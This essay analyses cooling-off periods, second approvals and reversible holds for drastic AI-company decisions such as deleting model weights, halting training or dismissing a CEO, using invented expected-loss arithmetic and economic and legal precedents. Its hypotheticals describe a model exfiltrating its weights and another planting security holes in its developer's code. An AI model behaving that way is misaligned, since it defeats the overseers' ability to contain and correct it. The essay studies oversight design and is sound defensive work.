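# Cooling-off periods, second votes and staged execution for irreversible safety decisions at AI companies

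## The decisions at stake and what makes them irreversible

A safety intervention is a step an AI company takes to reduce danger from an AI system or from the people running it. Most interventions are routine, like blocking a user or tightening a filter. The three drastic ones are deleting a model, halting its training or use, and removing the chief executive. All three are hard to undo, at least in part, and people are most likely to choose them when frightened and short of time.

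Institutions that handle other drastic decisions, from parliaments to nuclear forces, often slow them down by making the decider wait, requiring a second person to agree, or carrying out the act in steps. Whether AI companies should do the same depends on how the harm done during a delay compares with the harm of acting wrongly out of alarm.

### What the decisions consist of

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file can run the model. Deleting the model means erasing every copy the company controls, including backups and checkpoints (copies that engineers save at intervals during training). Taking a model out of service is a much smaller step because the weights stay in storage.

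A company can halt training, the computation that produces a model's weights, separately from deployment. Halting deployment means withdrawing the model from customers, the company's own staff, or both. Postponing a release is a mild form of halting.

Removing a leader means that the board of directors dismisses the chief executive, which ends that person's authority to give orders. Someone has to separately revoke their access to the company's computers.

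### Who can give the order

OpenAI's monitoring stops work automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system from which the company can also stop research jobs by hand. Model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the central system goes down. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, response teams investigate incidents and can act to contain them.

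Halts that last weeks tend to come from executives. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to the release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay to training. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

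The standing rules at both companies leave such decisions to senior leaders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the directors. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes every final deployment decision after advice from an internal safety group, according to policy extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

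It is less clear who decides on deletion. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to deleting a model's weights in one extreme situation but did not name who would give the order. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights, but it presents this control as protection against theft and disclosure and does not specify whether it also covers deletion.

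The board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did when they removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Outside trustees such as Anthropic's have influence mainly through the directors they elect.

### What comes back, at what cost and how soon

An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost so much that nobody would. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a company can judge it in practice by asking what it could restore after each act, what that would cost and how long it would take.

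A halt is the easiest of these decisions to reverse. The weights and checkpoints survive, so a training run can resume roughly where it stopped and a service can start answering again. The company cannot recover the lost time, during which expensive computers may sit idle, customers may leave and rivals carry on. It also may not regain the trust of customers who had built their work on the service.

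Anthropic argues in its current policy that the loss can also damage safety, because if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from the research organisation GovAI, largely accept the reasoning. The argument is much weaker against a two-day halt than a six-month one, so a halt becomes less reversible the longer it runs.

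Whether a company can reverse a model's deletion depends almost entirely on whether a copy survives. It can restore the model from a single backup. Without one, it can train a new model on the same data with the same code, at roughly the original cost, but the result will probably be similar rather than identical because training involves a good deal of randomness. Investigators would lose the model they would most want to examine when checking whether the alarm was justified, so a mistaken deletion destroys much of the evidence that it was a mistake. Deletion also doesn't affect copies outside the company's control. If a thief already has the weights, the company would permanently lose its own copy without stopping the thief from using the stolen one.

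A board can easily reverse a dismissal formally by voting again, and Altman was back in his post within five days. But the reinstated leader now knows which directors voted for removal, some staff may have publicly taken sides, and the directors who acted may have to leave. A second attempt to remove the leader would then be harder than the first, even if the case for it were stronger.

Waiting can also lead to harm that no later vote can undo. A model might copy its weights to an outside server while a committee deliberates, or a leader facing dismissal might use the time to replace directors or destroy records. This is the main difficulty with any rule that imposes delay, so it matters a great deal whether a reversible hold is available. A reversible hold is a temporary measure, such as a pause or a suspension, that limits harm while people make the final decision.

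Each drastic act has a milder alternative of this kind. Engineers can cut a model's network connections and lock its weights away instead of deleting it, and a board can suspend a chief executive instead of dismissing them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed several holds for models, including blocking some responses, substituting a less capable model in one subject area, and moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Around the first pause, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and "preliminary evidence" that a coming model might meet OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability.

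A hold is only worth having if it prevents the feared harm while it lasts. For example, a suspended executive whose passwords still work can do most of what the board was worried about.

### False alarms, missed dangers and panic

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that is not real. A missed danger is a real danger that the procedure fails to act on in time. Rules that make intervention harder generally reduce the damage from false alarms but increase the number of missed dangers. They can improve on this tradeoff only if people use the extra time to learn something.

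A panic-driven error means acting on an alarm before making checks that were available in time. Suppose a monitor reports that a model is trying to copy its weights to an outside server. Engineers can cut the connection in one minute and read the logs in an hour. Cutting the connection before reading the logs is not an error, even if the report turns out to come from a software fault. But if the engineers then erase the weights without reading the logs, they have made a panic-driven error, even if the logs would have confirmed the report.

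Now suppose that the engineers cannot cut the connection and the copying will finish in ten minutes, too soon for them to check the logs. Erasing the weights might still be the wrong choice, but not because they panicked. A compulsory delay helps when engineers have time to check the logs but skip them, whereas here it would guarantee that the copying finishes.

Companies already accept false alarms when the response has little downside. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic had a similar rule in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If staff could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had passed it. This is sensible when the consequence is stronger safeguards.

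Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that the company treated as past the threshold needed stronger security. If Anthropic could not provide that security at once, it would use interim measures, and if those were inadequate too, it would delete the weights. Under these rules, Anthropic could have deleted a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The company expected to need its stronger restrictions only rarely, and it replaced the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 contains no instruction to delete weights, and Anthropic has separately promised to preserve the weights of models it has released.

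### Four safeguards, and what the published frameworks contain

Four kinds of procedure might prevent panic-driven errors:

- A **cooling-off period** is a fixed minimum time between a decision and its execution, during which the deciders can withdraw it.
- A **second approval** or **second vote** means that another authorised person must agree, or that the same body must decide the same question again after an interval.
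- **Ratification** lets someone act at once in an emergency, but the act lapses unless a wider body approves it afterwards.
- **Staged execution** means carrying out a decision in steps, with the steps that nobody can undo coming last.

The natural place to look for these is AI companies' published safety frameworks, which describe the model capabilities that would be dangerous and what the companies would do about them. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Generally, a company would stop if a model gained a dangerous capability before the company had adequate protection against it.

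The details vary. Microsoft committed to pausing both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, would restrict deployment if its safeguards on use were inadequate and pause further development if its security was inadequate. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, would halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready, even if it had found no danger. xAI set numerical limits for deployment, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Meta came closest to a reversible hold followed by a check, because it would pause development while it investigated whether anything would still prevent the model's abilities from leading to a catastrophe.

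None of the halting passages that METR quotes includes a waiting period before the halt or a second vote to confirm it. Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include neither. The frameworks mostly specify the trigger for a halt and the condition for ending it.

The extra approvals apply to decisions to proceed. Anthropic's board and its trustees must both approve a risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that the company's models add little to risks that other developers already create. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Several senior managers would review the document and each could veto the run, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*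 (2026). A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. The "speed limits" that Amodei (2026) wants in legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would also slow AI development without changing the power to stop it.

This lopsidedness is reasonable for halts, because someone can lift a mistaken halt. It doesn't help with deletion or dismissal, where stopping may itself be irreversible. The frameworks contain little about leaders in any case. Anthropic does recommend that, once AI can automate research on a large scale, developers restrict the ability of all insiders, including the chief executive, to get around the rules on using models. That would limit what a dangerous leader could do, but it doesn't address how to remove one.

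The missing safeguards may exist in unpublished company documents. OpenAI has an internal incident response plan, and Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to write and rehearse procedures for pausing training. Either the plan or the procedures could include a second approval.

Anthropic has loosened its halting conditions. Williams and Freund describe how the February 2026 rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause whenever the company could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic justified this partly by arguing that the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly halt. An automatic halt can therefore lead a company to miss dangers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It still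 commits to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Outside those cases, a few people now use their judgment to decide whether to halt, possibly on short notice.

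## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of a wrong act

A company can use simple arithmetic to work out how long it should be willing to wait before an irreversible act, such as deleting a model, and which facts would change the answer.

### The longest wait worth having

Suppose a monitor reports that a model has been planting security holes in the code it writes for its developer, and frightened managers want to delete it. A review would show whether the report is right, but it takes several days. The comparison needs five quantities:

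- p, the chance that the danger is real
- E, the loss from an irreversible act taken on a false alarm
- c, the harm per day while a real danger runs on
- h, the daily cost of a reversible hold, such as taking the model off coding work
- t, the length of the review in days

The comparison here rests on three generous assumptions: the review always reaches the right answer, deletion ends a real danger at once, and a hold stops all the harm while it lasts. If the danger is real, the company ends up deleting the model whatever it does first, so the value of a dangerous model doesn't affect the comparison.

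Deleting at once is a mistake only if the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost (the average over many similar alarms) is (1 − p)E. Waiting t days without a hold costs c per day if the alarm is true and nothing if it is false, so its expected cost is pct. Waiting t days behind a hold costs ht, because the company bears the hold's daily cost, h, whether or not the danger is real.

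Unprotected waiting beats immediate deletion as long as pct is smaller than (1 − p)E. Setting the two equal gives the longest wait worth having:

t = (1 − p)E / (pc)

As an invented example, with losses in arbitrary units, let p be 0.3, E 100, c 20, h 2 and t 5. Deleting at once has an expected loss of 0.7 × 100 = 70. Waiting five days has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 × 5 = 30 without a hold and 2 × 5 = 10 with one. The break-even wait is 70 / 6, or about 11.7 days, without a hold and 70 / 2, or 35 days, with one.

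The break-even unprotected wait is very sensitive to p, the chance of a real danger, because p appears on both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the wait to 3.3 days, and at 0.9 it is about 13 hours. A fixed cooling-off period that suits doubtful alarms will therefore be much too long for alarms that are almost certainly true.

A hold is better than unprotected waiting whenever h is less than pc. With these numbers, that is true whenever the chance of real danger is above one in ten, so the company should often impose a hold even when it thinks the alarm is probably false.

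### When the review makes mistakes and the hold leaks

Real reviews are sometimes wrong. Suppose a review wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten and wrongly clears one real danger in twenty, and that a missed danger costs 500. The wrong confirmations add 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7 to the expected cost of waiting, and the wrong clearances add 0.3 × 0.05 × 500 = 7.5. Unprotected waiting now costs 44.5 and holding costs 24.5, while deleting at once still costs 70 because it involves no review. The longest unprotected wait that is still better than deleting at once drops from 11.7 days to about 9.3.

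If c rises to 50, so that a real danger does more damage each day, the loss from unprotected waiting is 89.5, which is more than the loss from acting at once. The break-even wait is 3.7 days, so a compulsory five-day cooling-off period without a hold would do more harm than good, even though the review is fairly accurate. With a hold, the loss is still 24.5, because the speed of the danger doesn't matter when the hold works.

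Holds don't always work, and in September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. If c is 20 again and the hold fails half the time, the company's total loss is 39.5: 10 from the hold, 15 from harm (half of the 30 it would suffer without a hold), and 14.5 from the review's mistakes. That is only slightly better than having no hold. If the hold failed more than two times in three, it would be worse than having none.

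| Invented case | Delete at once | Wait unprotected | Wait behind a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review, c = 20 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Review makes mistakes, c = 20 | 70 | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Review makes mistakes, c = 50 | 70 | 89.5 | 24.5 |
| Review makes mistakes, c = 20, hold fails half the time | 70 | 44.5 | 39.5 |

A hold that sometimes fails can still help a lot when the danger is fast. With c at 50, a hold that fails half the time has an expected loss of 62, which is worse than a reliable hold but better than deleting immediately.

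The table also gives a rough idea of what a sound hold is worth. Compared with the next best choice, it saves 20 per alarm at c = 20 and 45.5 at c = 50. A company gets that saving only if it built the hold before the alarm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a similar argument that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend very freely on expertise, testing and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build and the time for a proportionate response may have passed once the danger is obvious. An isolated network for a suspect model is a much smaller project, but engineers still can't set one up in the ten minutes after an alert.

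### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Economists worked out the theory behind this in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop a natural area if it can never restore it. Their example was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. If the authorities don't yet know how valuable the forest will be, cutting it down takes away their chance to decide later with better information, a loss that ordinary accounting leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance "quasi-option value". Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

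Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. There are two periods. The owner can develop the land now, or leave it and decide again in the second period, by which time the uncertainty has gone. Fisher compares two ways of valuing the choice to leave it:

- One analyst replaces the uncertain future with its average and picks the option that looks best on average.
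- Another analyst recognises that the owner will see the facts first and then pick whichever option is actually best.

The second valuation is never lower than the first, because an owner who learns the facts can always ignore them. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations.

The invented numbers for the suspect model work the same way. In the case of the perfect review, an analyst who forgets that the company will learn anything would expect waiting to add a loss of 30 and leave the company with the same gamble, which has an expected loss of 70. The total would be 100, so the analyst would delete the model at once. An analyst who remembers the review would count only the 30. The difference of 70 is the quasi-option value of not deleting yet.

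The company must weigh a positive quasi-option value against the losses from delay. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the firm expects to gain from new information. In the example, the information is worth 70 and each day of unprotected delay causes a loss of 6, which gives the same limit of 11.7 days.

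Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory for business investment at length in a 1994 book. In the case Fisher takes from them, a firm can build a factory whose cost it can never recover. The price of the factory's product will either rise or fall next year and then stay at that level. If the firm builds now, it is stuck with the factory if the price falls. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen. So a factory that looks profitable on average may not be worth building yet. Fisher proves that this option to postpone is mathematically the same as the environmental economists' quasi-option value. Postponing is valuable only because the firm learns something while it is still free to choose.

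Waiting is worth most when the choice is close. The company could also ignore the alarm, which at p = 0.3 would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 500 = 150. If the chance of real danger were one in six, ignoring the alarm and deleting the model would each have an expected cost of about 83, and a perfect review would be worth that full amount. As the evidence favors one option more strongly, the review is less likely to change the decision and so is worth less. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a quite different problem, in which an animal or robot chooses between two rewards but can only estimate the value of one of them. Delay is often the best strategy there when the rewards are initially hard to tell apart and observing for longer loses little.

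### Inaction can be irreversible too

The main objection to delaying decisions is that waiting may also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein (2008) discusses this problem for climate change in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. A government that delays emissions cuts keeps its money but lets gases build up that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Acting early prevents some of that buildup, but the government can't recover the money it spends on equipment, and it may come to rely more on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Sunstein concludes that "wait and learn" makes sense only if little is lost by waiting.

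Economists disagree about whether delay or a wrong act usually does more harm. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and inflexible policy often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, which would favour a less protective policy. Sims then revisits that finding for cases where damage becomes irreversible beyond a tipping point. In an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein argued for special precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic, partly because people underestimate the expected loss.

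Deleting a model removes the option of studying or using it, but leaving it running may remove the option of containing it. Option value therefore favours whichever step keeps the more valuable choices open, not delay as such. That step is often the hold. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes accepting a loss to freeze the existing situation while new information comes in, and h is that loss per day.

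The average daily harm from waiting, c, can include irreversible harm. Suppose a dangerous model does no steady damage, but each day there is a 4 percent chance that it copies its weights to an outside server, causing a loss of 500. Then c is still 20. If the loss is 5,000, c rises to 200 and the longest unprotected wait falls to 28 hours, even with a perfect review.

A larger catastrophe also makes the review's mistakes matter more. Suppose the hold works perfectly but the review still clears one real danger in twenty, and a missed danger now means a loss of 5,000. The expected loss from holding and reviewing is then 92, which is worse than deleting at once. After a clean review, the chance of real danger would still be about 2.3 percent. With a possible loss of 5,000, keeping the model would carry a larger expected loss than deleting it, so managers who believed these numbers would delete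 it whatever the review found. The review would be worth doing only if it missed fewer than about 3.5 percent of real dangers, or if the company kept the hold in place and continued testing.

The rarer a harmful behaviour is, the more testing is needed before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much for tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Suppose a regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. If the harm occurs at a rate of one in a hundred, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure. At one in ten thousand, the minimum is 92,097, well beyond current practice. A five-day review could plausibly include enough tests for the more common harm, but not for the rarer one.

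Courts have long weighed irreversible harm on both sides when deciding whether to grant preliminary injunctions, which are orders made before trial, when the facts are still incomplete. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the American judge Posner (1986) gave a formula for this decision. A judge should grant the injunction if the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the permanent harm the plaintiff would suffer without it, is greater than the defendant's chance of winning, multiplied by the permanent harm the defendant would suffer with it. In the notation used here, that amounts to acting if pM is greater than (1 − p)E, where M is the loss from a missed danger.

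In that case a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, which held unsold stock estimated at $10 million to almost $30 million. The maker was insolvent, so the distributor might never collect damages even if it won at trial. But an order to continue the relationship might push the maker into bankruptcy, or make its bankruptcy harder to survive. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate the maker if the order turned out to be wrong.

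A bond of this kind makes a mistaken order easier to undo, and a secure backup copy would do the same for a mistaken deletion. If a backup cut E from 100 to 10, deleting the working copies at once would cost 7, less than the 10 that a five-day hold costs. Making an act easier to undo can therefore replace a waiting period, provided the backup doesn't also preserve the danger.

Posner's formula is for a single decision, but a judge can reopen a preliminary injunction at any time. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that courts should make more use of this power. He thinks the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to stop one side from using the delay before judgment to put a remedy out of reach, for example by disclosing a trade secret. In his view, the judge should weigh the permanent harm from acting and from not acting, and how much the court is likely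 to learn as the case goes on. The order can last a day, a week or a year. Bray also warns judges against trying to prevent every interim harm. By the same reasoning, a company can choose a less burdensome hold that allows some harm over a more burdensome one that prevents all of it, unless the harm allowed could be catastrophic.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows p. Posner conceded that judges usually cannot put numbers on the factors in his formula, and *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called his effort "an abomination in theory and practice". Some losses may also be hard to measure on a single scale. Sunstein notes that people who mourn an extinct species don't think of it as a sum of money, and some people may feel similarly about a unique model.

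Managers who don't know p, the chance of real danger, can still work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. With the original loss figures and the review that makes mistakes, deleting at once is better than a five-day unprotected wait only if p is above about 42 percent. If a working hold is available, the threshold is about 70 percent. Managers who disagree about whether p is 20 or 35 percent can still agree not to delete yet.

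This arithmetic doesn't help much if the managers are panicking. A frightened person who puts the danger at 95 percent will calculate that there is no time to wait, and the delay is meant to correct that judgment. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for writing rules in calm conditions than for deciding whether to follow them during an alarm. If a company wants an estimate on the day, it would do better to get it from someone other than the person demanding the deletion.

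The arithmetic also assumes that the procedure doesn't affect the danger, but a model or a leader may respond to it. Suppose a dangerous leader has a one-in-five chance of using the five days to make removal impossible. In the case with c = 20, that adds nearly 30 to the expected loss from unprotected waiting, enough to make immediate dismissal the better choice. A published waiting period would make this worse because the leader would know exactly how long they have. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper about companies adopting AI, repeats an older warning from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to come. A board that warns a leader before securing its own votes and the company's computers may have none of these.

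Finally, a wait may produce no new information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to learn as a condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's original setting, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. At an AI company it mostly arrives because somebody reads the logs or runs a test. If nobody does, five days of unprotected waiting add a loss of 30 and the company then faces the same gamble as before, for a total of 100. With a hold the total is 80, which is still worse than deleting at once. A wait without an investigation can help only if people calm down and decide better, which experiments can test.

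A hold can cut off information. If engineers take a suspect model out of service, they stop seeing how it behaves in service. They may learn more by running it on an isolated network with fake tasks, though this adds some risk.

For a halt lasting months, the useful information comes from safety research rather than from a review of logs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit and reach every level of capability no more than a year late. Gan takes many of the figures from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company needs enough safety knowledge to cut the danger from its final model by a factor of about 57. Gaining that knowledge would take about 17 months if the company put all its computing power into safety research, and it has at most 30 months in total. So if safety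 research is less than 57 percent as productive as in Gan's central case, no schedule can meet both the risk limit and the deadlines.

Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones. A pause in development removes only the first danger while it lasts, so a company that stops training but keeps its current models in service still incurs part of c every day.

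## Mandatory waiting periods

A cooling-off period can give people time to calm down or to learn something new, and the two effects need different rules. The right length depends on how long fear or anger lasts if the aim is calm, and on how long the checks take if the aim is information.

### Setting the timer

The rule has to specify when the waiting period starts. Before deleting a model, a company could count from the alarm, from the executive's order, or from when the order reaches a reviewer. Counting from the alarm is a poor choice because if managers argue for three days before ordering the deletion, a three-day wait will have run out before anyone has reviewed the order.

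The starting point should also be hard to dispute later. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests one for a different decision, a company's use of a new model in its own work. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. Changing the weights would change the hash, so the company couldn't test one version and then use another. "The end of training" would be a much vaguer starting point, because developers save many versions of a model and may keep training any of them.

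The reviewer needs to hear about the decision immediately, since someone who hears on the fourth day of a five-day wait has only one day left to review it. Telling the person the decision is about is riskier. A board can hardly judge a chief executive's conduct fairly without hearing the executive's side, but it can secure the company's computers before telling the executive.

The rule must also specify what people may do during the wait. During a five-day wait before deletion, a model could stay in service, run only on an isolated network, or sit in storage. If the danger is real, only keeping the model in service exposes the company to the full daily harm. The rule should forbid anything that would compromise the review, such as erasing logs.

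Whoever gave the order should be able to cancel it, because the wait exists to allow that. It is harder to decide who may shorten the wait. If a frightened manager can waive it, it will disappear in the cases it was written for, but if nobody can, the rule will sometimes prevent a company from averting a disaster. Wang would let the auditor release one named version early for one specific incident, such as when a harmful model is already doing damage and a patched model could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the exception. Reviewing the exception afterward works for a release because the company can stop using the model. A deletion cannot be reversed, so an exception for deletions would need all its checks beforehand.

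### When the time runs out

Suppose again that a monitor has reported a model for planting security holes. Managers have ordered its deletion, engineers have isolated it, and reviewers have five days to decide. If nobody decides within that time, the default on expiry determines what happens. The table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example.

| Default on expiry | What happens to the model | Expected further loss |
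|---|---|---|
| The order takes effect | Engineers delete it | 70 |
| The order lapses | It goes back into service | 150 |
| The hold continues | It stays isolated | 2 per day until someone decides |

The same five-day timer can therefore end with the model kept or deleted, depending on the default. The default also lets one side win by delaying, for example by missing meetings or asking for more documents. Delay helps those who want to keep the model if the order lapses when the timer runs out, and those who want it deleted if the order takes effect.

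Continuing the hold is the best default for an undecided case, provided that somebody eventually finishes the review. Otherwise the company permanently shuts down a model without anyone deciding to. A sensible rule would be to pass the case to another named person and keep the hold until that person decides.

A default can also force a halt that nobody has ordered, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unanswered alerts. In other cases, the end of the wait only permits an action, and nothing happens unless somebody takes it. France, for example, has a 48-hour delay before parliament can vote on a no-confidence motion.

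American labour law has a more elaborate waiting period. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the president can ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout that would endanger national health or safety. Work resumes for up to 80 days while the two sides negotiate. After 60 days, a board of inquiry reports on the employer's last offer. The workers then vote on that offer by secret ballot within 15 days, and officials have five more days to certify the result. If there is still no agreement, the court order ends and the strike can legally resume.

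The Taft-Hartley Act combines a reversible hold with a schedule for producing information, and both sides are free to act again when the hold expires. President George W. Bush used it in 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports after employers had locked out the dockworkers, and the two sides reached a deal before the 80 days were up. We can't tell from that outcome whether calmer tempers, new information or the approaching deadline produced the deal. The hold also favored the employers, because a union that can't strike loses much of its bargaining power.

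### Experiments on calming down

The clearest evidence that emotion fades comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often reject very unequal offers, apparently out of anger, even though it costs them money.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the ultimatum game with 168 students in Maastricht, who divided 10 euros in pairs. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. The others filled in the questionnaire after seeing the offer but before deciding, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. With the delay, acceptance rose from zero to 66 percent for offers of 1 euro and from 16 to 75 percent for offers of 2 euros. The delay made no significant difference for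 higher offers.

The responders learned nothing about the offer while they waited, so new information can't explain the change. The topic of the questionnaire didn't matter. One version asked about things like favourite colours, another resembled an intelligence test and a third asked about social justice. But each group had only 42 responders, and the percentages for low offers come from just some of them.

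It is also unclear whether the delayed decisions were better. The responders who waited were more willing to take the money, but a person may reasonably want to punish a greedy offer. Grimm and Mengel ask which decision reflects what people really prefer. Similarly, an incident team might recover its judgment after a pause, or it might only become more willing to tolerate a risk it had been right to reject.

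*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a larger experiment, with 1,250 people recruited over the internet, that found a smaller effect. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep eight units out of ten. Responders learned only after answering that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some pairs played for cash, at one euro per unit. The others played for lottery tickets with the same average value but a small chance of winning 500 euros, to imitate high stakes.

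| Payment | Responders offered the unequal split | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes are high, which would be encouraging for boards, but the evidence is thin. Rejections fell by eight in the lottery group and by three in the cash group. Everyone who changed their answer had also gone through the game's decision page a second time, so some may have responded to being asked again rather than to the passing of a day.

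Grimm and Mengel made people wait ten minutes before giving any answer, whereas Oechssler and colleagues let them answer first and then wait a day. People may stick to a position once they have taken it, which could explain why the shorter wait seemed to have more effect, although neither experiment tested this. If that is the explanation, a company should delay the first vote on a drastic step as well as the step itself.

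### Evidence from gun sales and doorstep selling

Handgun laws provide evidence about decisions with much graver consequences. Many American states have at some time made buyers wait before collecting a handgun, typically for two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses records from 1970 to 2014 to compare changes in deaths in states that introduced a wait with changes elsewhere, adjusting for poverty, alcohol consumption and other possible causes. Waiting periods were associated with 17 percent fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state.

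States may adopt waiting periods at times when violence would have fallen anyway, so Luca and colleagues also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17 percent drop in gun homicides. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent over the longer period, but that result didn't hold up when the analysis included a separate long-term trend for each state.

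Later work makes the homicide result look doubtful. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, from 2024, estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they came into force. It estimated that waiting periods changed gun homicides by a factor of 0.99, with a 95 percent range of 0.87 to 1.14. A 17 percent reduction, a factor of 0.83, falls outside that range. For all gun deaths the estimate was 0.95, with an 86 percent probability of some reduction. Other summaries of the research reverse the earlier pattern. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports better evidence for suicides than for homicides, and *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. Waiting periods probably prevent some deaths, but nobody can be confident about how many or of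 which kind.

These studies also can't isolate the effect of calming down. The Brady Act created its five-day wait to give the police time for a background check, so the police could also gather information during the wait. Luca and colleagues adjusted for background checks, but their estimate of the checks' effect varied with the method. They also suggest that a delay might make a buyer miss a brief opportunity to use the gun, or deter people whose bad motives are temporary.

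In November 1998 the federal government replaced the five-day wait for handgun purchases with an almost instant computerised background check, and many states then dropped their own waits. That was reasonable if the wait existed only to allow time for the check, but if it also saved lives by letting tempers cool, those states gave up that benefit without meaning to. An AI company could make the same mistake if it drops a waiting period because new software can read a week's logs in a minute.

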